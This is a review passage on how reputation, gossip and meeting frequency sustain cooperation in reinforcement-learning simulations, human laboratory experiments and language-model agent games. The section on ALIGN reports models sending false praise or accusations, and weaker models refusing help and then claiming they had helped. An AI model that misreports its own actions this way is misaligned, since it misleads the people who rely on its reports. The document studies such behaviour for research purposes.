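In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that LR2's formula can discourage the agents it is meant to reward, because it multiplies losses as well as gains. With β = 0.5, an exploited cooperator takes the full loss if its reputation is perfect, but only half if it has no reputation. Their method, COOPER, does not change the reward. Agents learn from the game's payoffs both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements.

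Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, and each step of play has three parts:

1. Gossip. One network combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours on a fixed social network. The agents exchange only numbers, unlike language models, which can gossip in sentences.
2. Action. A second network chooses a move, using the partner's score and an estimate of the agent's own standing.
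3. Update. A third network revises the partner's score from both players' moves in this meeting and their previous one.

In training, the order changes to gossip, update, action, so the action network learns from scores that already take the latest meeting into account. The error signal passes back through it to the gossip and update networks, which therefore learn to produce scores that help the agent choose well. But these scores reflect the partner's move in that same meeting, which the agent couldn't have known when it acted. Song and colleagues tested the method without the gossip or update network, but those tests can't show how much this mismatch matters.

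Most of the experiments had ten agents and episodes of 50 steps. All agents paired off at random in each step, so a given pair met once in nine steps on average, or about 5.6 times per episode, which is enough for some direct reciprocity.

Song and colleagues first put a single COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules, which defected against anyone whose reputation was not above 0.5. The fixed agents raised a partner's score by 0.25 each time it cooperated, so a partner starting at 0 passed the threshold after cooperating three times. The COOPER agent learned to accept the initial losses. When it had a central position in the network, its good opinion of the others also spread through gossip, and they began to cooperate with each other. This is the reverse of the experiments with steering agents, because here one learner changed the behaviour of a fixed population.

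When all ten COOPER agents learned from scratch, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, they cooperated about 73% of the time on a network with a few highly connected members. Standard learners with the same observations but no scoring networks ended up defecting even when c was only 0.1. COOPER agents cooperated less without the gossip network and did not learn to cooperate without the update network. Cooperation fell to 47% when agents could misreport their scores. It was 56% when all scores started at −1 and 38% when they all started at 1.

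The agents learned rules that look nothing like the theory's assessment rules. When everyone could gossip with everyone, an agent lowered its score for a partner by about 1 after cooperating with it and raised the score by about 1 after defecting. It cooperated with partners whose score was above −0.3 and defected against those below −0.6. Two agents who start with scores of 0 therefore alternate between cooperating, which lowers both scores to about −1, and defecting, which returns them to about 0.

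Song and colleagues call this an equilibrium because an agent that defects once out of turn gets 0.5 and then −0.3, which totals 0.2, the same as keeping to the pattern. But as they state the rule, an agent's score for its partner depends only on the agent's own last move. Against agents following this rule, a partner that always defected would receive help every other time and average 0.25 a meeting, compared with 0.1 for taking turns. The agents had settled into a pattern that none of them happened to exploit. High cooperation at the end of training therefore does not show that learners have built a reputation system that deters cheating.

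### How often the agents met

The six studies differ in where the assessment rule comes from, who can see the result and how often two given agents meet.

| Study | Assessment rule | Who sees reputations | How often a pair meets | Meeting rate varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Given, then learned in a last experiment | Everyone | 1 round in 9 | Only through population size |
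| Orzan and colleagues | Given | The current partner | Every round for 200 rounds, in 1 epoch out of 45 | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Learned | The agent and its neighbours | Every round on the grid | Only by changing who plays whom |
| Zhao and colleagues | Given | No agent directly | Every round | No |
| Wu and Silva | Given | Each agent sees its own, plus its opinions of tablemates | 2 rounds in 7 | No |
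| Song and colleagues | Learned | Each agent has private scores and hears its neighbours' | 1 step in 9 | Only through population size |

No study changes the meeting rate alone, but three change it along with something else. Anastassacos and colleagues found that a 20% share of steering agents was enough in populations of different sizes. Two given agents meet less often in a larger population. The result therefore suggests that, as the theory predicts, the meeting rate matters little when a central observer gives every agent a public label.

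Ren and colleagues replaced the grid with random pairs and found 99% cooperation at every temptation they tried, including the highest, where the grid gave 15%. If these runs also had 400 agents, a given pair met about once in 399 rounds. Rare meetings did no harm here because an agent's reward includes its reputation, which it keeps from one partner to the next. Cooperation was still at least 98% when agents played four random opponents per round, but it fell to zero with eight.

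In Song and colleagues' simulations, where agents' scores are private, cooperation fell from 73% with 10 agents to 40% with 30 and 34% with 60. The researchers lengthened the episodes so that each pair still met about five times, but the average wait between meetings grew from 9 steps to 59. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the longer wait lowers the effective discount factor between meetings from 0.92 to 0.63, just above the c/b of 0.6 that a pair needs to enforce cooperation by itself.

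Song and colleagues suspect slower gossip instead, since news had to pass through about three links in the largest network and fewer than two in the smallest. Each pair also had less practice in the larger populations. All three populations trained for 30,000 steps, so a given pair met about 3,300 times among 10 agents and about 500 times among 60. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the ten agents and their network, but letting them play and gossip in only one step out of six and training them six times as long. Gossip and practice per meeting would stay the same, and only the wait between meetings would grow.

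## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have compared people who keep the same partner with people who change partners all the time, using the same payoffs and game length. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had students at the University of Pittsburgh play a prisoner's dilemma for cash in groups of 6 or 14. Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 cents, and mutual defection paid each 10 cents. A player who defected against a cooperator got 30 cents, and the cooperator got nothing. After every round, the game had a 10% chance of ending, so δ was 0.9 and a game lasted ten rounds on average. Most sessions ran for about 100 rounds, or roughly ten games, which gave the students time to learn.

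In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, students kept one partner for a whole game in some sessions and drew a new partner at random every round in others. They never learned who their partners were. The payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium under both arrangements. With a fixed partner, grim trigger can sustain cooperation with a δ of only 0.5. With changing partners, the students could use the contagion strategy, in which one defection spreads until everyone defects. The first student to defect in a group of 14 would average about 16 cents a round instead of 20, and students whose partners defected would have good reason to defect in later rounds.

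### Fixed and changing partners

The table shows how often the students cooperated.

| Partner | Group size | First round of the session | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for a whole game | 14 | 48.2% | 46.2% | 63.4% |
| Same for a whole game | 6 | 50.0% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| New every round | 14 | 42.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| New every round | 6 | 55.6% | 17.8% | 12.1% |

Students behaved much the same under both arrangements at first, but their behavior diverged with experience. Cooperation grew with fixed partners because many students who had mostly defected early on began to cooperate. With changing partners, it rose slightly at the start of each new game and then fell back. Duffy and Ochs attributed these rises to a few hopeful players who kept trying to restart cooperation, though fewer did so as the session went on. Groups of six did not cooperate significantly more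 than groups of 14 in statistical tests, but the experiment had only three or four sessions for each group size.

In four more sessions, Duffy and Ochs changed how players were matched partway through, without warning. Two groups had learned to cooperate with fixed partners. When they started changing partners every round, cooperation dropped at once and soon approached zero. Two other groups had learned to defect with changing partners, and they cooperated much more as soon as they had fixed ones. These students heard the new rule read aloud and reacted before they had any experience of it, whereas a Q-learner could have adjusted only through the payoffs it received after the change.

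The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of meeting rarely, because students who changed partners also couldn't recognise them. A student whose fixed partner defected knew that the next round would be against the same person. A student in a group of 14 met any given person about once in 13 rounds and couldn't tell when.

### Groups of four strangers

Anonymous strangers can do much better than this. In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) put students at Purdue University in groups of four and paired them at random every round. Each student in a pair got 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got 5. After each round, the chance of another was 0.95. Each student played five games, and no two students were in the same group more than once.

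Forty students took part in each of four versions, which differed in what players could see or do.

| What players could see or do | Cooperation | Share of the possible gain realised |
|---|---|---|
| See their own partner's move, without names | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| See all moves in the group, without names | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| See their own partner's move, and pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | 74.2% | 65.2% |
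| See all moves in the group, with an identifier for each player | 81.5% | 81.5% |

In the basic version, which gave players as little information as Duffy and Ochs did, cooperation rose from 55.2% in the first two games to 66.5% in the last two. Showing players the other pair's moves without names made no difference. In principle, it should have strengthened the threat of punishment, because all four players could have started defecting as soon as anyone did. But few people wanted to punish that way, and they reacted much less to a defection in the other pair than to one by their own partner, which drew a strong reaction.

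Identifiers helped, but Camera and Casari's analysis of individual choices suggests that players mostly used them for direct reciprocity. They defected against people who had cheated them, kept cooperating with the others, and largely ignored how a partner had treated anyone else. In a group of four, two players meet every third round on average, so at δ = 0.95 the effective discount factor between their meetings is 0.86, which is more than high enough for pairs to enforce cooperation by themselves. Camera and Casari see the result as a sign of how much institutions such as credit histories matter, but it is better evidence that people who can recognise each other can keep cooperating despite gaps of a few rounds between meetings. The identifiers may also have deterred some cheating from the start, since 87% of players cooperated in the first round of a game, compared with 73.5% in the basic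 version.

Cooperators paid to punish their partner in 58% of their meetings with defectors, even though punishing cost 5 points and a player who cared only about money would gain nothing from punishing a stranger. Of those who paid, 75.5% cooperated in the next round, compared with 46.7% of cheated cooperators who did not pay. The people who paid may have been more committed to cooperation anyway, but the option also let victims respond to a cheat without defecting against the next, possibly innocent, partner. The fines used up part of the gain, so the group's earnings rose less than its cooperation did.

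### Why the two experiments differ

Group size explains part of the gap between 59.5% cooperation at Purdue and 7.5% in the Pittsburgh groups of 14. Camera and Casari also ran groups of 14 with their own payoffs and δ, and cooperation was 23.6%. These groups played only one game, so the fairest comparison is with the 55.2% cooperation in groups of four during their first two games. Information cannot explain the gap between Purdue and Pittsburgh, because players in both saw only their own partner's move.

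That still leaves 23.6%, compared with 10.5% in the first half of the Pittsburgh sessions. Both experiments used a form of the donation game in which cooperating gives the partner 20, but cooperating cost 10 in Pittsburgh and 5 at Purdue. The Purdue games also lasted twice as long on average. Because the experiments differed in both cost and game length, the data cannot be used to separate the effects of the two. The Pittsburgh students also stayed with the same group from game to game, so a bad experience in one game could lower their hopes for the next.

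One ratio combines group size, length of play and the cost of cooperating. It divides what a player would lose if their current partner defected at all their future meetings, M(b − c), by the cost saved by defecting now, c. At a ratio of 1, two players who recognised each other could only just enforce cooperation without help from others.

| Experiment | Arrangement | Ratio | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
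| Duffy and Ochs | 14 people, new partner every round | 0.7 | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 people, new partner every round | 1.8 | 14.9% |
| Camera and Casari | 14 people, new partner every round | 4.4 | 23.6% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Fixed partners | 9 | 50.5% in groups of 6, 54.9% in groups of 14 |
| Camera and Casari | 4 people, new partner every round | 19 | 59.5% |

Cooperation rises with the ratio across all five arrangements in the table. This is suggestive at most, since five is a small number and the arrangements differ in other ways too. The pattern is also a little surprising, because players without names couldn't carry out the punishment that the ratio measures. A likely reason for it is that when a small group plays a long game, cheats soon meet their victims again, whether or not the victims recognise them.

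Small groups are also more likely to have no member who spoils cooperation for the rest. In three extra sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 students how many of the other 13 in their session would have to cooperate in a single round before they would do so themselves. A third said they would never cooperate. Among the others, the median answer was eight. Only 26% of the students then cooperated in that round, far fewer than most of the willing students required. In the repeated game that followed, cooperation averaged 4.3%.

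Contagion breaks down if even one person always defects, as Ellison warned. In the basic version of a game at Purdue, 73.5% of players cooperated in the first round. If people chose independently at that rate, everyone in a group of four would cooperate in the first round 29% of the time, and everyone in a group of 14 only 1% of the time. Groups of four actually did so 36% of the time. In the Pittsburgh groups of six, where the rate was 55.6%, the same calculation gives 3%.

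### The chance of another round

Experiments with fixed partners show more precisely how the chance of playing again affects cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) had 198 UCLA students play games in which the chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. Once they had some practice, they cooperated about 9%, 27% and 37% of the time, respectively.

To test whether people cooperate more in longer games simply because they are longer, Dal Bó had another 192 students play games of exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the games with an uncertain end. Players cooperated more when the end was uncertain, even when the expected length was the same. In the first round, 46% cooperated when the game would last four rounds on average, and 35% when it would last exactly four. By the fourth round, the figures were 35% and 11%.

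Students also responded to fairly small differences in payoffs. Dal Bó used two payoff matrices, with grim trigger thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. When the chance of another round was 1/2, cooperation could be an equilibrium only in the game with the lower threshold. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in that game and 3% in the other. Hardly any of the students can have calculated a threshold, so they presumably sensed how much they stood to lose.

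Even so, 19% is low. Both games have a risk dominance threshold of 0.67, so at a chance of 1/2, a player who thought the partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect would have done better to defect. A chance of 3/4 is above that threshold, but mutual cooperation still reached only 21% and 26%. This fits Dal Bó and Fréchette's conclusion that cooperation becomes common only where it is the better choice despite considerable doubt about the partner.

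Their survey also shows how much of people's response to the prospect of future rounds is learned. They pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies, all with fixed partners or single rounds, and estimated how often people cooperate in the first round of a game. The estimates below are for payoffs where T − R and P − S are each half of R − P.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
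|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people cooperate almost as often with a partner they will probably never see again as with one they will meet many times. By the fifteenth game, the difference in cooperation rates is 61 percentage points. Experiments that give people only one game, as the earliest ones did, therefore understate the effect of future meetings. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, likewise found that experience reduces cooperation to low levels when cooperation cannot be an equilibrium.

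### Doubt about others and mistakes in reasoning

People may fail to cooperate because they don't trust their partners, or because they don't realize that cooperating would benefit them. Researchers can separate these causes by replacing the partners with robots and telling players exactly what the robots will do.

Duffy and Xie studied random matching by placing each of 22 students in a community with 11 robots that followed the contagion strategy. The students knew the robots' rule from the instructions. The chance of another round was 0.75. Ten students played in randomly drawn groups of six, where defection would spread fast enough to make cooperation the better choice. They cooperated 73% of the time in the first half of the session and 87% in the second. The other 12 played in pairs, where defection spread too slowly to deter cheating, and they cooperated about 36% of the time throughout.

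So most people can learn that defecting is a bad idea if they are sure it will set off a wave of defection. In the Pittsburgh groups, cooperation was also the best reply to partners who used contagion, yet it fell to 4.5% among 14 people. The most plausible reason is that the students didn't expect one another to use contagion, and their own answers about single rounds suggest they were right. The comparison with the robot game is loose because that game had different payoffs and six players at a time.

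People make mistakes even when they know how their partner will play. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had 100 students and 149 online workers each play 24 games against a robot they knew played grim trigger. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, a player should cooperate in every round if the chance of another round is above 1/2 and defect in every round if it is below. Two students and one online worker did this without error.

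Participants made mistakes in both directions. When the chance of another round was 0.4, more than half cooperated in the first round, although defecting would have earned them more on average. At 0.7, about a quarter defected, although cooperating would have earned them more on average. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, even though their screens showed that the robot would now defect whatever they did. Others cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. This became more common with experience, even though the chance of another round never changed during a game, so they had no more reason to defect later than at the start. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking earned more and tried less often to resume cooperation after defecting.

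Duffy and colleagues used the estimates in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey to predict how often people would cooperate with human partners. After 25 games, first-round cooperation should rise from 16% when the chance of another round is 0.1 to 63% when it is 0.7. Against the robot, the students' cooperation rose from 10% to 76%. Knowing the partner's strategy therefore made people respond more sharply to the chance of another round. At 0.7, it closed about a third of the gap between 63% and full cooperation, and mistakes account for the rest. This split is rough because the figures come from different people in different experiments.

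These mistakes make it harder to infer people's strategies from their cooperation. Some cooperation between people who will seldom meet again may come from misjudging the future, and it could fade as they gain experience.

### Records of what a partner did before

In theory, records of past play could replace repeated meetings. Duffy and Ochs tried two simple kinds of record in their groups of 14 with changing partners. In three sessions, each player saw the partner's last move before choosing. In four others, each saw the average payoff in the partner's last meeting. An average of 20 meant that both players had cooperated, 15 meant that one had defected, and 10 meant that both had defected.

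Players cooperated 17.3% of the time when shown a new partner's last move and 17.6% when shown the average payoff, compared with 7.5% without information. Only the increase for average payoffs was statistically significant. With either kind of information, cooperation stayed far below the 54.9% seen with fixed partners, and it did not trend upward as it did with them. Duffy and Ochs concluded that keeping the same partner matters more than knowing a new partner's history.

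The theory of records suggests a narrower conclusion because these payoffs form a donation game. In that game, a record of a player's own moves gives nobody a strict reason to punish defectors, and anyone who does punish them looks like a defector in the next round. A single act of cooperation also erased any earlier cheating from the record. The experiment therefore tested weak records in a game where records of this type are least reliable. It did not show what people would do with a record that didn't count justified punishment as defection.

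Other experiments have found larger effects, at least at first. Duffy and Ochs describe one by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in which chance picked one of two strangers to decide whether to give the other a large sum or keep a small one. When giving was expensive, people gave much less if their partners could not see a score based on past behaviour. In another, by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000), showing parts of a partner's history strongly affected early cooperation, but by Camera and Casari's figures cooperation fell from 25.1% in the first two games to 10.8% in the last three. Duffy and Xie mention a later trust game in which information about past play significantly increased both trust and repayment among randomly matched strangers.

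### Remembering who did what

Players in the Pittsburgh and Purdue experiments could look up past rounds on their screens. That removes a burden that falls on people who deal with many others and keep no notes. To see how much forgetting could matter, suppose players in the Pittsburgh game recognised each other and used tit-for-tat, but forgot a partner's last move with probability f and then acted the same way whatever it had been. Cheating saves 10 cents now and costs 20 at the next meeting, but only if the victim remembers. It fails to pay when

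D(1 − f) ≥ 1/2.

With a fixed partner, D is 0.9, so players could forget up to 44% of the time. In a group of six paired at random, D is 0.64 and the limit falls to 22%. In a group of 14, D is 0.41, and even perfect memory would not be enough. Rarer meetings therefore lower the limit on forgetting, while giving each player more people to keep track of and more rounds in which to forget.

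## Experiments with language-model agents

The learners in the simulations start with random or arbitrary behaviour and change it as they receive payoffs. A language model has trained on a huge amount of text before its first game, including a good deal about reputations, grudges and the prisoner's dilemma. It can also use the rules to work out what an action will lead to before trying it. In most experiments its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during play, so it adapts only through its prompt, the text it reads before each decision. Researchers add the history of play, messages from other agents and the model's own notes to the prompt.

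Simulated learners have to discover what a reputation is for, but language models mostly don't. *The Reciprocity Gradient* contrasts language models, which can gossip from the outset, with its own networks, which start with random settings and exchange a single number with no prior meaning. Experiments with language models therefore can't show whether payoffs alone would have taught agents to use reputations. The models named below date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

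### A game in which no pair meets twice

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models in a donation game where helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. Nine copies of one model play 36 rounds, one for each possible pair. Each agent plays eight rounds, four as donor and four as recipient. Because no pair meets twice, an agent can't repay a donor who helped it or retaliate against one who didn't.

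The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the main experiments, it also says that rounds continue indefinitely and that the discount factor is 0.99, although play stops after round 36. Without gossip, only the recipient learns what the donor did. With gossip, the recipient picks one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a short public message about the donor. Later donors read all the messages before deciding. Zhu and colleagues call this system ALIGN.

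The table shows how often donors helped, in per cent. The last three columns are variations on the game with gossip.

| Model | Class | No gossip | Gossip | Known last round | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 90 | 27 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8 | 60 | 0 | 62 | 50 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0 | 94 | 54 | 1 | 24 |
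| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | Reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0 | 98 | 2 | 97 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0 | 73 | 0 | 65 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 4 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models. Each figure averages only five runs, and the standard errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 with gossip exceed 20 points, so the ranking of the weaker models is unreliable.

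Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when five agents played a prisoner's dilemma with the same costs and benefits. Without gossip, the reasoning models always defected, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91% of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 17% for LLaMA 4 Maverick to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking switched on. In a simulated market, sellers run by this DeepSeek model supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time when buyers could post reviews and 11% when they could not. Sellers run by o4-mini supplied them about 82% of the time with or without reviews.

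### Reasoning and chat models

With gossip and δ = 0.99, reasoning models cooperated 85% of the time on average and chat models 87%. They differed more when cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. If everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction leads to defection throughout, with or without gossip. The reasoning models hardly ever cooperated in that case, but two of the chat models often did. Cooperation can't be an equilibrium at δ = 0.1 either, because δ is then less than c/b, which is 0.2. There the reasoning models cooperated 14% of the time on average and the chat models 50%.

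Some of the models' written justifications include the relevant calculation. At δ = 0.5, a donor who helps pays 1 now, receives 5 on its next turn, pays 1 on the turn after that, and so on. If everyone cooperates, this is worth

(0.5 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.5²) = 2.

DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking arrived at about 2 as well, and helped.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, not less cooperative in general as earlier work had suggested. The averages support this, though the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean. Kimi-K2 helped in half of its decisions at δ = 0.1, where a selfish agent should never help. The study classes Qwen3-235B-Instruct as a reasoning model, but the CoopEval benchmark classes a smaller Instruct model from the same family as non-reasoning. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without thinking,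 because the underlying model is the same. Both modes always defected when there was no gossip or the last round was known, and both cooperated at least 80% of the time with gossip when δ was 0.5 or more. They differed most clearly at δ = 0.1, where the model helped 27% of the time without thinking and never with it.

### Is defection the only equilibrium without gossip?

Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that, without gossip, defection is the only equilibrium even if the game never ends. Their result seems to contradict contagion theory, which shows that agents can sustain cooperation even when each sees only its own meetings.

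The proof assumes that a donor never meets the same recipient again and that everyone else acts only on public information. Under these assumptions, nothing a donor does can affect how others treat it later. The assumption about public information rules out contagion. Suppose Alice refuses Bob, Bob then refuses Carol because Alice refused him, and Carol refuses Alice because Bob refused her. No pair has met twice, yet Alice's refusal has led to her being refused. Bob and Carol acted on private experience, which the proof doesn't allow.

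The conclusion may still be right for the game as defined, but for a different reason. A finite group eventually runs out of new pairs, so an endless game without rematches needs an unlimited supply of agents. If partners come at random from such a population, Alice will almost never meet anyone affected by her refusal, and contagion fails for the reason Pei gives. The models' 0% is therefore a sensible response to the game in their prompt, but it doesn't show that rational agents without gossip must defect in a finite community that allows rematches, because contagion can work there.

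The proof that gossip can sustain cooperation is subject to the punisher's dilemma. In the proof, donors refuse to help anyone accused of defecting in a message, and recipients truthfully report every refusal, so a donor who punishes a defector loses its own good standing. Donors can avoid this problem by ignoring complaints from recipients who were already in bad standing, which they can check in the message log. Even then, recipients have nothing to gain by telling the truth, because their reports don't affect how others treat them.

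### Defectors, liars and one-bit gossip

To test how well ALIGN handles cheats, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused and never sent messages. The others helped it less as its refusals accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused, falsely praised each other and falsely accused the others. For most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the liars. If this test kept the usual schedule, however, the two liars met only once, so between them they could send one message of false praise and at most seven false accusations. Liars who met repeatedly could distort the record far more.

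Some ordinary agents also sent false messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a defector for cooperating, and Qwen3 accused a cooperator of defecting. When donors could publish reports about themselves, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking still cooperated 100% of the time and o4-mini 94%, but LLaMA 4 Maverick fell from 94% to 15% and Qwen3 from 69% to 0%. Weaker models often refused to help and then claimed to have helped, even though the recipient would report the refusal. One Qwen3 donor reasoned that later readers might not know whom to believe, because there was no track record in the first round.

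Zhu and colleagues also replaced written gossip with a single digit, 0 or 1. Average cooperation across the eight models fell from 86% to 43%, but was 77% when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. o4-mini cooperated only 20% of the time without this explanation and 99% with it. So most of the loss came from the lack of a shared convention rather than the shortness of the message. This agrees with the theory, in which one bit can be enough if everyone reads it the same way. Words already have shared meanings, whereas the COOPER agents, which gossip in numbers, had to develop theirs during training.

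Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may rely on ideas about reputation and punishment that they learned in training. Small changes to the set-up also greatly changed how often some models cooperated. When agents could no longer keep notes on their own reasoning, cooperation fell to zero for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 but rose from 60% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Removing hints about how to find an equilibrium lowered LLaMA 4 Maverick's rate from 94% to 58%. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking and o4-mini stayed at 97% or above in both tests, so their results are the most trustworthy. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for systematic tests of this kind. Its case study keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the agents' personas, the wording of the rules and the format of their memory.

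### The same partner or a stranger with a record

ALIGN compares reputation with having no information at all. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared it with keeping the same partner. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
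- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who can keep the proceeds.

Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. In the repeated versions, the chance of another round was 80%, and agents saw the last three rounds. In some of these versions, agents kept the same partners. In others, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent meetings, sometimes with the histories of the agents that partner had met. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that agents achieved. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equals the rate of cooperation because the payoffs form a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

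| | Single game | Same partners | New partners, recent record | New partners, record and its background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Keeping the same partners worked better than reputation in every game. Agents cooperated less in all four games when they knew the background to a partner's past actions. In theory, this information should help, because it lets an agent tell a justified punishment from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

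The models punished bad records but did little to reward good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which weakens the incentive to build a good record. But partners lack a history only in the first round, so some of this difference may come from what happened in later rounds rather than from how the models respond to a good record.

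The agents also responded oddly to the chance of future rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, cooperation was 86%, 77% and 84% when the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With new partners and a recent record, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% and then 32% as that chance rose, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. With the background added, the rates were 47%, 36% and 41%.

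Part of the fall may come from how Tewolde and colleagues measured cooperation. They ran 15 rounds in every case and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. The first three rounds count for 66% of the result when the chance of another round is 0.7, but only 34% when it is 0.9. If cooperation declines over the rounds as agents encounter defectors, the measured rate will fall as the chance of another round rises, even if that chance has no effect on how the models behave in any given round.

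Fixed partners may not increase cooperation in every model. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared open-source models with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated considerably more with fixed partners than with shuffled ones. Most of the models either cooperated at high rates in both conditions or cooperated more when partners were shuffled. Giving the models the history of play or presenting the game differently did not make them behave consistently like people.

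CoopEval also includes two arrangements that do not depend on future meetings. A mediator can play on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. A contract can make players who defect pay those who cooperate. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. On average, mediators achieved 70% of the possible gain and contracts 80%, both more than repeated play. These results are promising for agents who will never meet again, but someone must carry out the mediator's plan or enforce the contract's payments.

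### Why reputation worked better in one study

Strangers in ALIGN's main test cooperated between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, strangers averaged at most 41% in the main experiments and 54% in the most favourable variation. One difference is that a good reputation was worth more in ALIGN. With δ = 0.99 and a helping cost of 1, an ALIGN donor who helps and keeps a good reputation can expect about 198 more in total than one who refuses and never receives help again. In CoopEval, a player who defects gains 1 and loses at most 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 in later rounds, so cooperating earns at most 3 more.

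This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning models in ALIGN still cooperated 70% of the time at δ = 0.5, where the net advantage was only 2. Written gossip can't explain all of the gap either, since cooperation in ALIGN averaged 77% with a single digit whose meaning everyone knew.

The make-up of the population is a more likely cause. All nine agents in an ALIGN run are copies of one model, so if that model tends to cooperate, every agent's partners do too. Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models, and one of them, GPT-4o, sometimes randomised to remain unpredictable even after working out which action was best. Such choices can leave defections on many agents' records, and the other models respond by defecting.

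The wording may matter as well. Zhu and colleagues call the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and remind donors that the recipient will publish a permanent message about them. Tewolde and colleagues call the actions A0 and A1, so that models can't recall familiar strategies, and leave each agent to decide which records deserve punishment. ALIGN's single digit had no agreed meaning, which created a similar difficulty. Cooperation there averaged 43%, close to CoopEval's 41%, though the match may be a coincidence. Researchers could test whether wording matters by running CoopEval's reputation games with copies of one model, first with neutral labels and then with named actions.

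### Strategies passed on as text

Neither study lets agents learn over many games. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had earlier tried this without changing any weights. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. A donor can give up any share of its units, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The richer half then survive, and six new agents write strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continues for ten generations.

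Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations in three runs out of five. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o gave slightly less over time. In the three runs where Claude became more generous, donors gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their units on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation takes off only above some initial level. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold, but the idea is consistent with the theory of basins of attraction, in which the initial share of cooperators determines whether cooperation spreads.

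Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups ended up richer on average, although they used this option in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini 1.5 Flash's groups used it in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

Vallinder and Hughes intended that no two agents would meet twice, but their setup made repeat meetings unavoidable. All 12 agents play in every round and switch roles each time, so the same six are always donors together. That allows only 36 different pairs for 72 meetings, so pairs meet twice on average. There was still little scope for direct reciprocity, because the prompt did not remind donors how their partner had treated them earlier.

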